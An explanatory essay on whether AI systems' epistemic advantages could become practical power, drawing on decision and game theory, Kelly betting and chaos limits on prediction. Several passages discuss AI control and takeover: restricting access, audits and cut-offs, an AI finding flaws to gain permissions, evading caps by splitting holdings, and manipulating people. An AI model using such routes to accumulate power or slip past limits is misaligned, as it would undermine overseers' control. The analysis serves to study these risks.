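# AI capability gains, epistemic advantage over humans, and practical power

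## What an epistemic advantage is and how it could become power

A party has an epistemic advantage when it knows or can predict something that matters to an outcome better than the people it deals with. Doctors have this advantage over their patients, and mechanics have it over car owners. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already outperform specialists at some recognition and prediction tasks, and their developers are working to extend that lead to most fields. If a system came to understand the world better than people do, would that give it power over them? Power here means the ability to use money, access, force, influence or authority to bring about outcomes that others would prefer to prevent.

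Suppose a grain trader learns, three weeks before the official crop report, that the wheat harvest in a large exporting region has failed. Wheat costs $200 a tonne and will cost $300 once everyone knows. She buys 10,000 tonnes for later delivery and makes a million dollars, at the expense of sellers who would have refused her price if they had known. Her purchase converts knowledge into money. Any step of this kind can be called a conversion, whether it is a trade, an intrusion into a computer, a persuasive argument or a decision that someone hands to the better-informed party.

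### Knowledge, intelligence and control

The trader need not be clever, since she may simply have driven past the fields. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates intelligence, knowledge and control, which tend to be confused here. One system is more intelligent than another in a field if, with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, it more often proposes hypotheses that pass a test. Knowledge is what the system can look up without running new experiments or breaking into anything. Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Capability, the word AI developers use most, is a looser term for whatever a system can do when given a task.

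An epistemic advantage can come from better reasoning, better records or access to a good instrument, and it is always an advantage over somebody. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) adopts a definition of an epistemic authority as someone or something in a substantially better position than a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time. Lange argues that some AI systems are to their users roughly what experts are to laypeople, because they find patterns in huge datasets that no human could reasonably discern. The trader has an advantage over the sellers, about wheat, for three weeks, but none over the farmer whose crop died. An epistemic advantage therefore requires far less than superintelligence, which is usually defined, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, as exceeding human intelligence in practically all domains.

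### The chain from capability to power

The argument that better AI leads to powerful AI has three steps, any of which can fail. First, gains in capability improve a system's understanding of the world. Second, some of that understanding goes beyond what people have. Third, the system, or whoever runs it, uses this advantage to gain money, access or influence.

The trader's knowledge is worth nothing if every trading house has the same satellite pictures, because wheat then already costs $300. What she believes also has to be true. If the fields look brown only because the crop ripened early, she owns 10,000 tonnes of wheat and makes no profit. She also has to be able to act on what she knows, which she can't do without credit. Luuk makes the general point that an agent that can neither act nor communicate has a negligible effect on the world, however much it knows. Finally, her lead has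 to last long enough, since a rival can drive out to the fields the next morning and a newspaper can print the story.

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the reason for this last condition in 1962. In his theory, one party has power over another when it controls something that the other values and cannot easily get elsewhere. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies the theory to companies whose AI systems store their customers' histories. By the same reasoning, a fact that anyone can look up gives no one power over others, even if it is important.

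Money is the simplest thing to gain from an epistemic advantage. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), which sorts power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, describes how holding data and knowledge also adds to the other kinds of power. It gives a business market intelligence, lets an adviser select the evidence for a policy, and helps target weapons. The trader could take her news to a ministry of agriculture instead of the exchange. If the ministry then asks her how much grain to import, she has a say in a public decision.

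An AI system's epistemic advantage over humans may give the people who control it an advantage over other people. If an AI system spotted the failed harvest, the trading firm would still make the million dollars. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that surveillance, prediction and persuasion can expand the influence of the people who control AI systems, even if the systems never act independently.

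### How a language model learns

Whether an AI system can know something that people don't depends partly on where its knowledge comes from. Most of today's best-known systems are built on language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

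Training begins with random parameters and an enormous store of text. At each position in the text, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is near zero if that probability was high and large if it was very low. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The parameters settle on values that capture regularities nobody programmed in, such as that drought ruins wheat, because a model that assigns a high probability to "poor" after a sentence about a rainless spring and the harvest that followed receives a smaller penalty than a model that does not. Afterwards, in post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers, on ratings that people or other models give its answers, and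 on problems with checkable solutions, where the program makes successful attempts more probable.

A model's training distribution is the range of data, and of patterns in the data, from which it learned. This range includes kinds of events that are familiar from the training texts, even when the texts don't mention the particular event. For example, a model trained before a harvest failed for lack of rain may well predict the failure if it receives that spring's rainfall figures, because such failures are familiar. A harvest failure caused by an unknown fungus that spreads unlike any earlier plant disease is outside the range, and old text is a poor guide to it.

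A model can thus have an epistemic advantage without discovering anything. It may combine a rainfall table, a soil survey and a shipping notice that no single person has read together. To produce new understanding, it must come up with a true and usable claim, method or model of the world that no person had and that the training data did not state. Some people doubt that a system trained on human writing could do this. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay from 2026, replies that AI systems will also learn from measurements of the world, and that even a million AI thinkers no better than the best humans would surpass people by working together at machine speed. This reply is mostly about what future systems might do and does not settle how much new understanding present training can produce.

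### Epistemic efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has proposed a demanding standard for a lead in knowledge. The entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* on Arbital, a site that explains technical ideas, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to you within some domain if you cannot predict directional biases in its estimates. The agent may still be wrong. In symbols, if q is the true quantity, a is the agent's estimate and I is everything you know, then your best expectation of q − a, given a and I, is zero.

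His example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence could not know the exact count, but you would have no grounds for expecting its estimate to be 10 per cent too low. The superintelligence could use any reasoning that led you to expect this error, and would already have made the correction.

The stock market is the nearest familiar case. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a hypothetical uncle who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because he likes Super Mario. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had heard of the game and one hedge fund found out about it, the fund would rush to buy shares, pushing the price up until the knowledge was no longer profitable. The short-term prices of heavily traded shares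 are efficient in Yudkowsky's sense for nearly everyone, because they can't predict whether tomorrow's price will be higher or lower than today's.

The grain trader is in the same position as the hedge fund. Before she buys, she can predict which way the wheat price is wrong. Her buying pushes the price from $200 towards $300, so if she wanted ten million tonnes instead of ten thousand, she would pay close to $300 for most of them. Trading openly on a single piece of knowledge therefore earns a limited sum. To become powerful through such knowledge, an AI system would need a steady supply of it, or a way of using it that reveals less than buying does.

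Yudkowsky pairs epistemic efficiency with instrumental efficiency, which means that the agent's strategy serves its goals at least as well as the best strategy you can think of. The supplement uses a chess example to show that better understanding can make up for fewer resources: Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would probably beat most people even after giving up a rook. Arbital rightly separates the two kinds of efficiency, since accuracy and power can each exist without the other. You may be unable to improve on a market price as a forecast, but a price doesn't make choices, and nobody can pay a stock market to design the best possible nuclear plant. Companies persist for years in mistakes that outside investors can see, because the investors have no way to profit from correcting them, yet many of these companies are very powerful.

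A comment on the Arbital entry objects that few arguments about superintelligence need an assumption as strong as efficiency. A system that is smarter than people in some ways already raises the safety problem, and nothing special happens when it becomes smarter in every way. A reply concedes that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. The objection seems right about power, since the trader may be predictably wrong about rice, interest rates and elections and still make her million. Efficiency would, however, remove a defence that people have against a merely better-informed opponent, which is to look for the subjects on which it errs and plan around them.

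### Where a lead in knowledge counts for most

A simple model from Luuk suggests that a lead can matter considerably even where everybody is ignorant. An agent has to choose which of many hypotheses to test, and a share r of them are productive. With probability b, which represents its intelligence, the agent picks the best productive one. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore b + (1 − b)r.

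Suppose two traders are searching for a district where the wheat has failed, one with b = 0.9 and the other with b = 0.1. If half of all districts have failed, their chances of finding one on each trip are 0.95 and 0.55, so the better guesser is less than twice as fast. If only one district in a hundred has failed, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, so the better guesser needs 1.1 trips on average and the other needs about nine. Guessing well matters more when fewer of the possible guesses are right, and in a poorly understood field most guesses are plausibly wrong.

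Luuk stresses that the speed-up can never exceed the ratio of the two values of b, here nine to one. That ceiling depends on the formula's assumption that b stays fixed as the field gets harder. If the weaker party's judgement fell towards zero in an obscure field while the stronger party's did not, the ceiling would rise without limit.

The formula also does not cover how long each trip takes. In Luuk's simulations, where a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Requiring slow authorization for some steps also reduced a highly intelligent agent's lead over an ordinary one in the digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the fast agent spent most of its time waiting. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not measurements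 of real AI systems, but they show how an agent can have a large relative advantage and still progress slowly.

### The case that capability is not power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar observation about testing time in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through the same kind of feedback loop but took more than two decades, because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the one before.

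Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim is that we should study power rather than intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and deny that it follows from capability, though they accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their account, the fear of losing control over AI assumes that capability leads to power, and power to loss of control. People who expect superintelligence tend to see little hope of keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, so they try to give powerful systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from becoming powerful, with measures such as giving each system only the access its task needs, audits, automatic cut-offs, and the financial and safety rules that already apply to large decisions. They also expect organisations to try a system in minor roles before trusting it with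 major ones. Their follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system could not remove them by improving its own design.

The wheat market supports this position. An exchange can cap how much wheat any one trader holds, a bank can refuse her a loan, and a government can halt exports, all without knowing anything about the harvest.

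Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the excess of knowledge will be large. They think AI should be compared with people who use AI, and they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this comparison guarantees human parity, since every advance in AI also counts for the human side. It points out that people long defended teams of human and computer in chess, until the human stopped adding anything around 2013. The objection is fair, but access to AI still matters. If the trader's rivals run a system as good as hers, she loses her lead whether or not the humans contribute. If she alone has the good system, she keeps her lead even though her rivals can use a worse one.

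The same essay concedes that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, which also takes courage and goals. It argues that an AI system does not need courage, will receive goals by default, and can hire both people and other AI systems. "Necessary" is too strong, since someone with enough authority can do great damage while understanding very little. A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people built the barriers their argument relies on, and others can understand a barrier better than its builders did. For example, a trader who knows how an exchange adds up holdings can split hers among ten accounts and stay under every cap. Luuk, who also prioritizes restricting control over limiting intelligence, concedes that this protection is weaker in purely digital domains. There, a system that finds a flaw can gain new permissions and read information it could not read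 before.

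## When knowing more pays, according to decision and game theory

The grain trader makes her million only because the sellers don't know what she has seen. Decision theory studies the value of information to someone who chooses alone, and game theory studies its value among people who respond to one another. Researchers in the two fields have worked out when better information raises its owner's payoff, which depends heavily on what the other parties know and whether they can refuse to deal.

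### Choosing alone

Suppose a prize of 100 lies behind one of two doors, each equally likely, and you may open one. A blind choice earns 50 on average. If you get a signal that points to the correct door 70% of the time, following it earns 70 on average, so the signal is worth 20. A perfect signal would be worth 50, which is the most that any information about the doors could be worth.

Free information can't lower your expected winnings, because you can always ignore it, but it has value only if it might change what somebody does. If you already gave the left door a probability of 0.8, a signal pointing right would only lower that to about 0.63. You would open the left door either way, so the signal would be worth nothing.

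Someone with a signal that is right 70% of the time can imitate one that is right 60% of the time by reversing hers at random one time in four. She can therefore earn at least as much with the stronger signal as with the weaker one. The statistician David Blackwell proved the converse in 1951: if one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second must be equivalent to the first with noise added. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended the comparison to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

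For many pairs of sources, neither passes this test against the other. A satellite picture of the wheat fields is better for some decisions, and a leaked export order is better for others. For the same reason, often neither of two parties knows more overall. An AI system may know far more than a doctor about published drug trials and less about the patient in front of her.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that you know how reliable your signal is. If you trust a signal to be right 70% of the time and it is right only 30% of the time, you win 30 on average and would have done better by guessing. *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies people who only partly know how their signals arise, and relates the value of information to their attitude towards ambiguity. People who take advice from an AI system are often in this position, since they may have little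 idea how accurate it is on their question.

### When other people respond

If an opponent hides the prize and has to pay it himself when you find it, the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Without a signal, his best plan is to hide the prize at random, and you win 50 on average. The 70% signal raises your average to 70 wherever he hides it, even if he knows all about the signal.

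The same reasoning applies to every two-player zero-sum game. Your best strategy without the information guarantees you some average payoff, whatever the opponent does. You can keep playing that strategy after you learn more, so the new information can't reduce the payoff you can guarantee.

The rules of this game force the hider to play. Suppose instead that he charges 50 a round and may stop whenever he likes. The game is fair until he hears about your signal, and then he stops. You lose nothing, because a fair game was worth nothing to you on average, but you can't profit from the signal either.

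In games where the players can gain from dealing with each other, extra information can hurt its owner. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded. Insurance is a simple example. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 tonnes in a dry year and 80 in a wet one, his neighbour will harvest the reverse, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. If they agree to pool their harvests, each gets 140 tonnes for certain. If a forecaster announces the weather before they sign, the lucky farmer won't sign. Each farmer's harvest still averages 140 tonnes, but he now bears the risk of a poor one. With the logarithmic preferences that Hirshleifer uses in his examples, a gamble between 200 and 80 is worth about 126.5 certain tonnes, so each farmer would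 pay up to 13.5 tonnes to prevent the announcement.

The first farmer does just as badly if he alone hears the forecast and his neighbour knows he has heard it. He would offer to pool only in a year that was bad for him, so the neighbour turns him down. He would be better off without the forecast. If he heard it secretly, however, he would gain, because he could pool in bad years and keep his whole harvest in good ones.

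Hirshleifer's main example shows how large the reward for secrecy can be. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will get 200 more next year if the year is good or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can put all her wealth into good-year claims at the old prices, publish the news, and sell some of the claims after their price rises. She ends up with about 167 units now and 333 later. If everyone had learned the news at the same time, prices would have adjusted before anyone could profit, and everyone would have had 100 now and 200 later, the same as without the news. The total amount of corn is unchanged, so her gain is entirely other people's loss.

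Information about next year's weather loses its value once everyone sees the weather. Hirshleifer distinguishes such foreknowledge from discovery, which means finding facts that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the melting point of a new alloy. A discovery can keep its value for much longer, and the discoverer can profit from it in more than one way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney was also the first person to know that cotton land, warehouses and shipping routes were about to change in value, and that he could have speculated on them.

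Hirshleifer describes three obstacles that would have limited such speculation. An inventor acting alone can bet only what he owns. If he looks for backers, he has trouble proving that his knowledge is real, since anyone can claim to know something valuable. And many other events might move the price of cotton while he waits. A company with a capable AI system probably has more of its own money to bet than Whitney had, but it would still face the other two obstacles.

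### Markets that close

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a market in which sellers lose because they know more than buyers. The quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should therefore be sold, but only the owners know how good their cars are.

Suppose the price is 1. Only people with cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. It is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.6, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car on offer is worth only 0.45 to a buyer. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of p to buyers, so no cars are sold.

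If the owners knew as little as the buyers, both sides would treat each car as average. Owners would accept anything above 1, buyers would pay anything up to 1.5, and everyone could trade. The owners' knowledge prevents all of these trades, even though no owner has lied.

Akerlof's real-world example was health insurance for older Americans. People have some idea of their own health, so when an insurer raises its price, the healthiest applicants drop out first, leaving it with sicker customers. He cited a 1956 survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. The figures fit his explanation but don't prove it, because older people also had less income and fewer had jobs that came with insurance.

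Somebody who can identify good cars and guarantee them could reopen the market, and Akerlof notes that such a merchant may earn up to the full difference between the price owners want and the price buyers will pay. He also warns that such institutions can become concentrations of power. People may refuse to deal with an AI company's system if they know it is better informed, but they may also come to depend on it to tell them which other sellers to trust.

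### Trading against someone who knows more

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) also begins with a grain trader, who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and has to decide whether to speculate. Milgrom and Stokey conclude that, under certain assumptions, she can't profit from the report, because anyone who understands why she wants to trade will refuse.

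One of their examples, adapted here to wheat, illustrates the argument with two traders and five possible crop reports. The first trader wants to bet a dollar, at even odds, that the harvest will fail, and the second would bet that it won't. Neither sees the exact report, but each can narrow it down.

| Report | Chance of a failed harvest | What the first trader knows | What the second trader knows |
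|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the report is number 3. Some reports are more likely than others, and after accounting for this, each trader believes they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Naive traders would accept the bet.

More careful traders would ask what they can infer from the other's willingness to bet. The second trader would refuse if he saw report 1. So if the first trader knew only that the report was 1 or 2, she could infer from his acceptance that it was 2, which is bad for her, and she should refuse. In the same way, the second trader should refuse when he knows only that the report is 4 or 5. When the report is 3, the first trader knows only that it is 3 or 4, but she can work out that he would have refused at 4. If he accepts, it must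 be 3, and her chance of winning is only a half. He can reason the same way about her, so neither has an advantage any longer, and if they dislike risk even slightly, both decline.

Milgrom and Stokey prove that this happens generally if traders dislike risk, have already made every exchange that was worth making for other reasons, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have common knowledge when they trade that everyone finds the trade acceptable. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. They use the result to dispute Hirshleifer's assumption that one informed person is too small to move the market. In their model, even one trader's attempt to use new information puts that information into the price.

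The conclusion looks too strong, and Milgrom and Stokey admit that it leaves a puzzle about why anybody collects information if nobody can profit from it, and how that information gets into prices. The Uneasy Money economics blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the model assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price and so avoids explaining how prices form. Real traders also break the four conditions all the time. A farmer sells wheat because a loan is due, and gamblers, as Hirshleifer observed, bet on horses because each thinks he knows best. In the wheat example, traders who think only one step ahead still make the bet, since at that depth they learn nothing new from the other's acceptance.

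The theorem is more useful for explaining where an informed trader's profits come from. She has to find people who need to trade anyway, who overrate their own knowledge, or who don't realise that she is better informed. A firm that trades on an AI system's predictions has to find the same kinds of people, and has good reason to hide its identity from them.

### Advice from someone with other aims

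If the trader advises the ministry of agriculture on grain imports instead, the ministry has to take into account that she also sells grain. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this situation, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects both. Later economists call such communication cheap talk when sending the message doesn't itself lower the sender's payoff and the receiver can't check whether it's true.

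The right level of imports, m, lies between 0 and 1, and the ministry considers every level equally likely. The ministry wants to import exactly m, and its loss is the square of its error. The trader wants it to import m + b, where b is her bias, and her loss is the squared distance from that level. If the ministry believed her exact figures, she would add b to each of them. The ministry knows this and would subtract b, but then she would add more, so it cannot rely on any exact figure she gives.

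A few coarse messages, such as "low", "medium" and "high", can still be credible. The ministry responds to each with the middle of its range. For the trader to report honestly, she must be indifferent between the two responses when her m lies exactly on the border between two ranges. Otherwise, she would misreport some values of m near the border. She prefers larger imports, so the upper response has to be further from the border than the lower one. With squared losses, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. For N messages, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1, the length of the scale.

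With a bias of 0.05, three messages fit, covering widths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four don't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, more than the full range of 1. With a bias of 0.25, not even two messages fit, so the trader can't tell the ministry anything useful. According to 2024 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk is also worthless to both sides whenever their interests are completely opposed.

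The trader suffers from this as well. At a bias of 0.05, her average loss is about 0.018 with the three messages, but it would be 0.0025 if she could bind herself to tell the truth. The ministry's average loss is 0.083 without advice and 0.016 with the three messages. If the ministry let her choose the level of imports, she would always choose m + b, and its loss would be only 0.0025. The ministry therefore does better by handing over the decision than by listening to her and deciding for itself. This holds even at a bias of 0.25, where her advice is worthless, since the loss would be 0.0625 instead of 0.083. She would then have the real authority, although the ministry would keep its formal right to decide. An adviser with somewhat different aims can therefore gain power with the agreement of the people she advises, because they can't use her knowledge as well in any other way.

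People are more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed in laboratory experiments that, as the theory predicts, senders convey less information when their preferences diverge from the receivers', but their messages consistently revealed more than it predicted. There is no strong reason to expect an AI system to deviate from the theory in the same direction.

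The result changes when the sender has evidence that the receiver can verify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which senders can withhold information but can't lie about it. If the trader has satellite pictures that the ministry can verify, she can show exactly how bad the harvest is, and if she withholds them, the ministry may suspect why. An AI system is in a similar position when it supplies a proof that people can check. When it supplies only a conclusion, people have to judge its aims, which is harder in practice than in Crawford and Sobel's model, where the receiver is assumed to know the sender's bias.

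### How a small edge compounds

A steady supply of good predictions can earn far more than a single one, because the owner can reinvest the profits. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. If the wire is always right, he bets all his money each time and doubles it.

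If the wire is right only 60% of the time, a gambler who stakes everything on every bet will almost certainly go broke. This strategy gives the highest average wealth, about 490 times the starting sum after 34 bets, but only because one gambler in 35 million wins every time and makes a huge fortune, while the rest lose everything. Kelly showed that the gambler should instead stake a fixed fraction of his capital, in this case 20%.

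Suppose a contract pays 1 if an event happens and costs r, and the event's true probability is p. With the best stakes and no fees, the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

G = p log₂(p/r) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

This quantity is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the prices, a standard measure of how far apart they are. For a true probability of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, it is 0.029 bits a bet, which means capital grows by about 2% a bet and doubles in about 34 bets. The web tutorial *The Kelly Criterion* considers a gambler with the same edge who starts with $100 and stakes $1 on each of 300 bets. He can expect to make $60. If he staked a fifth of his capital each time, he would typically finish with about $42,000.

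As a gambler's edge shrinks, the growth rate of his capital shrinks faster. If the true probability is 0.55 rather than 0.6, his edge is half as large, but doubling his capital takes about 138 bets instead of 34. An overconfident gambler who believes the probability is 0.6 when it is 0.5 loses half his capital about every 34 bets. In general, a gambler's growth rate is the distance of the price from the truth minus the distance of his own estimate from the truth. His capital can therefore grow even if his estimate is badly wrong, as long as the market price is further from the truth. Whether AI forecasters are closer to the truth than market prices is an empirical question.

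By this formula, a gambler who started with $1,000 and made one such bet a day would have a trillion dollars in under three years, though in practice several things would stop him long before then.

Most markets are thin, meaning few people will take the other side of a large bet. If nobody will accept a stake above $1 million, the gambler wins an average of $200,000 a bet however rich he is, and he needs 5,000 bets to go from $1 billion to $2 billion. His own buying also moves the price. Kelly noted that extra betting on an underpriced outcome makes its odds less generous, and thought the same feedback probably operates in the stock market. If the gambler's purchases raise his average price from 0.50 to 0.58, doubling his money takes about 840 bets. If fees bring the full cost to 0.60, he shouldn't bet at all.

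Imitation does more lasting damage to his advantage. Other people can watch the price and infer what he knows. In Milgrom and Stokey's model, traders learn so much from price changes that each could forget her own private information and lose nothing. Rivals can also buy the same data or train a similar system. The price is then already close to 0.60 when he arrives, and he needs to know something new. The formula describes growth only while there are enough mispriced bets for his capital.

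### Conditions for conversion

An AI system, or the people who run it, can turn an epistemic advantage into power only if the knowledge changes some action before it spreads and is closer to the truth than what the other side relies on, such as a market price or a ministry's own estimate. The gains compound only if many more opportunities follow, large enough to absorb the proceeds of the earlier ones. An AI system that can study thousands of small markets at once might meet this last condition better than a human trader, though each market would still limit what it could earn there.

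Trades and advice also need another party's consent. That party may still agree to deal with a better-informed system if they have good reasons to, can check its claims, or don't know that it is better informed. Otherwise, they can protect themselves by refusing, even if they don't understand the information it has.

Refusing to deal with a better-informed party is no defence when that party can use its knowledge without consent. Someone whose computer has a flaw known only to an attacker is like the hider who isn't allowed to stop the game. He can look for the flaw or disconnect the machine, but he can't decline the attack. Similarly, a company that discovers a cheaper way to make fertiliser doesn't need its competitors' agreement to use it, and they may lose customers to it even if they know exactly how well informed it is.

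## Limits on what any predictor can know

The gambler in Kelly's model makes money only while his estimates are closer to the truth than the market price. For some events, nobody can get much closer. Physicists know the half-life of radium precisely, but none of them can say when a particular atom will decay. Forecasting error is irreducible if no forecaster could remove it using obtainable information. Where most of the error is irreducible, a system could be far more intelligent than people and still know little more than they do about what will happen.

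### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that it would need perfect measurements, because many systems are chaotic, meaning that small errors grow exponentially. Approximate knowledge of such a system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future.

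Suppose your measurement of a system is off by e, the error grows by a factor of k at each step, and a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches E. After n steps the error is e × kⁿ, so your predictions last for

n = log(E/e) / log(k)

steps. The measurement error appears only inside a logarithm. If errors grow tenfold a day, an instrument ten times as precise extends the forecast by one day, and the next tenfold improvement adds only one more. Extra computing power doesn't help once the calculation adds less error than the measurements do.

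Weather is the standard example. According to Heninger and Johnson, simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Shorter forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and they guess that this is because exponentially growing computing power has been applied to an exponentially harder problem. The grain trader could not use any simulation in May to find out whether rain will fall on a certain field on 10 July. She can still find out how often July is dry there, because the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its particular states aren't. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

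### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The research group AI Impacts calculated the limit on prediction for a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius, with 5 cm gaps between them. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

Two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, towards a disk of radius R. They hit its curved surface at points where it faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls' paths then diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. When they reach the next disk, across a gap of L, they are at least 2dL/R apart. With these dimensions 2L/R is 5, so the distance between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

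If two balls start an atom's width apart (about 10⁻¹⁰ metres) and each bounce makes the gap five times larger, they will be about 2.4 cm apart after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it. Placing the ball more precisely doesn't help, because its velocity would then become less certain under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. No player, however intelligent, can plan more than about 12 bounces ahead.

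A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for only about three bounces. Being a million times more precise would extend that to only 12, but a player who could predict 12 bounces would easily beat one who could predict three.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses "headroom" for the distance between human ability and the best possible ability. Tic-tac-toe has none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as computers have shown. An epistemic advantage over people depends on headroom, so a limit on the best possible ability matters only because it limits headroom.

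### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are much better at pinball than others, even though nobody can predict the ball for long. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball with a flipper and then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic.

Frequent correction also works. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, she would need to predict only one bounce ahead, and an error of a tenth of a millimetre would typically still be under a millimetre when she corrected it. Control can even remove the chaos. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but vibrating its pivot fast enough holds it upright. The grain trader may not need a forecast either if she owns silos, because she can buy after good harvests and sell after bad ones.

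An agent that steers events has to keep observing and acting. If it must adjust its plan every day, it needs access every day, and people can take that access away or react to what it does. AI Impacts uses chaos to dismiss stories in which an AI system makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends with the system controlling the world. Somewhere along the chain, the outcome would depend on something unpredictable. This argument seems right, but it rules out only plans that have to run without correction.

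People may be hard to predict because neurons, like pinballs, can behave chaotically, both individually and in small networks. AI Impacts estimates that errors in predicting these neurons typically multiply within a second. Even a perfect copy of a brain might soon diverge from the original. Heninger and Johnson think this could make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people, though they say it is unclear how much the chaos in neurons affects behaviour. But swindlers manipulate people without simulating their neurons, by relying on regularities such as most people's readiness to trust a familiar voice, and a better-informed system could do the same.

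### How close people are to the ceiling

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that uncertainty accumulates so quickly that it limits how intelligent anything can usefully be. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to assume that humans are close to them.

Some of the best evidence on the limits of prediction comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. The most accurate participants, whom the organisers called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions. Yet they predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Most people must therefore be well below the limit of how accurately events can be predicted, but the results don't show how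 far below it the superforecasters are.

Sotala adds that predictability depends partly on the predictor. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables. But more variables won't always help. Klein and Daniel Kahneman observe that the 20th century would have gone very differently if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls, but they doubt that anyone could say how.

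The consequences of a surprising event may be easier to foresee than the event itself. Sotala cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's argument that superforecasters might not have predicted the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could have predicted much of what followed, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban. An AI system could therefore gain an advantage from events it failed to foresee by working out their consequences before anyone else.

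### Strategy over long horizons

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that superior skill gives less of an advantage as plans get longer. In their account, forecasting errors grow with the time horizon until they level off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated forecaster can have a large advantage before that point but has none after it.

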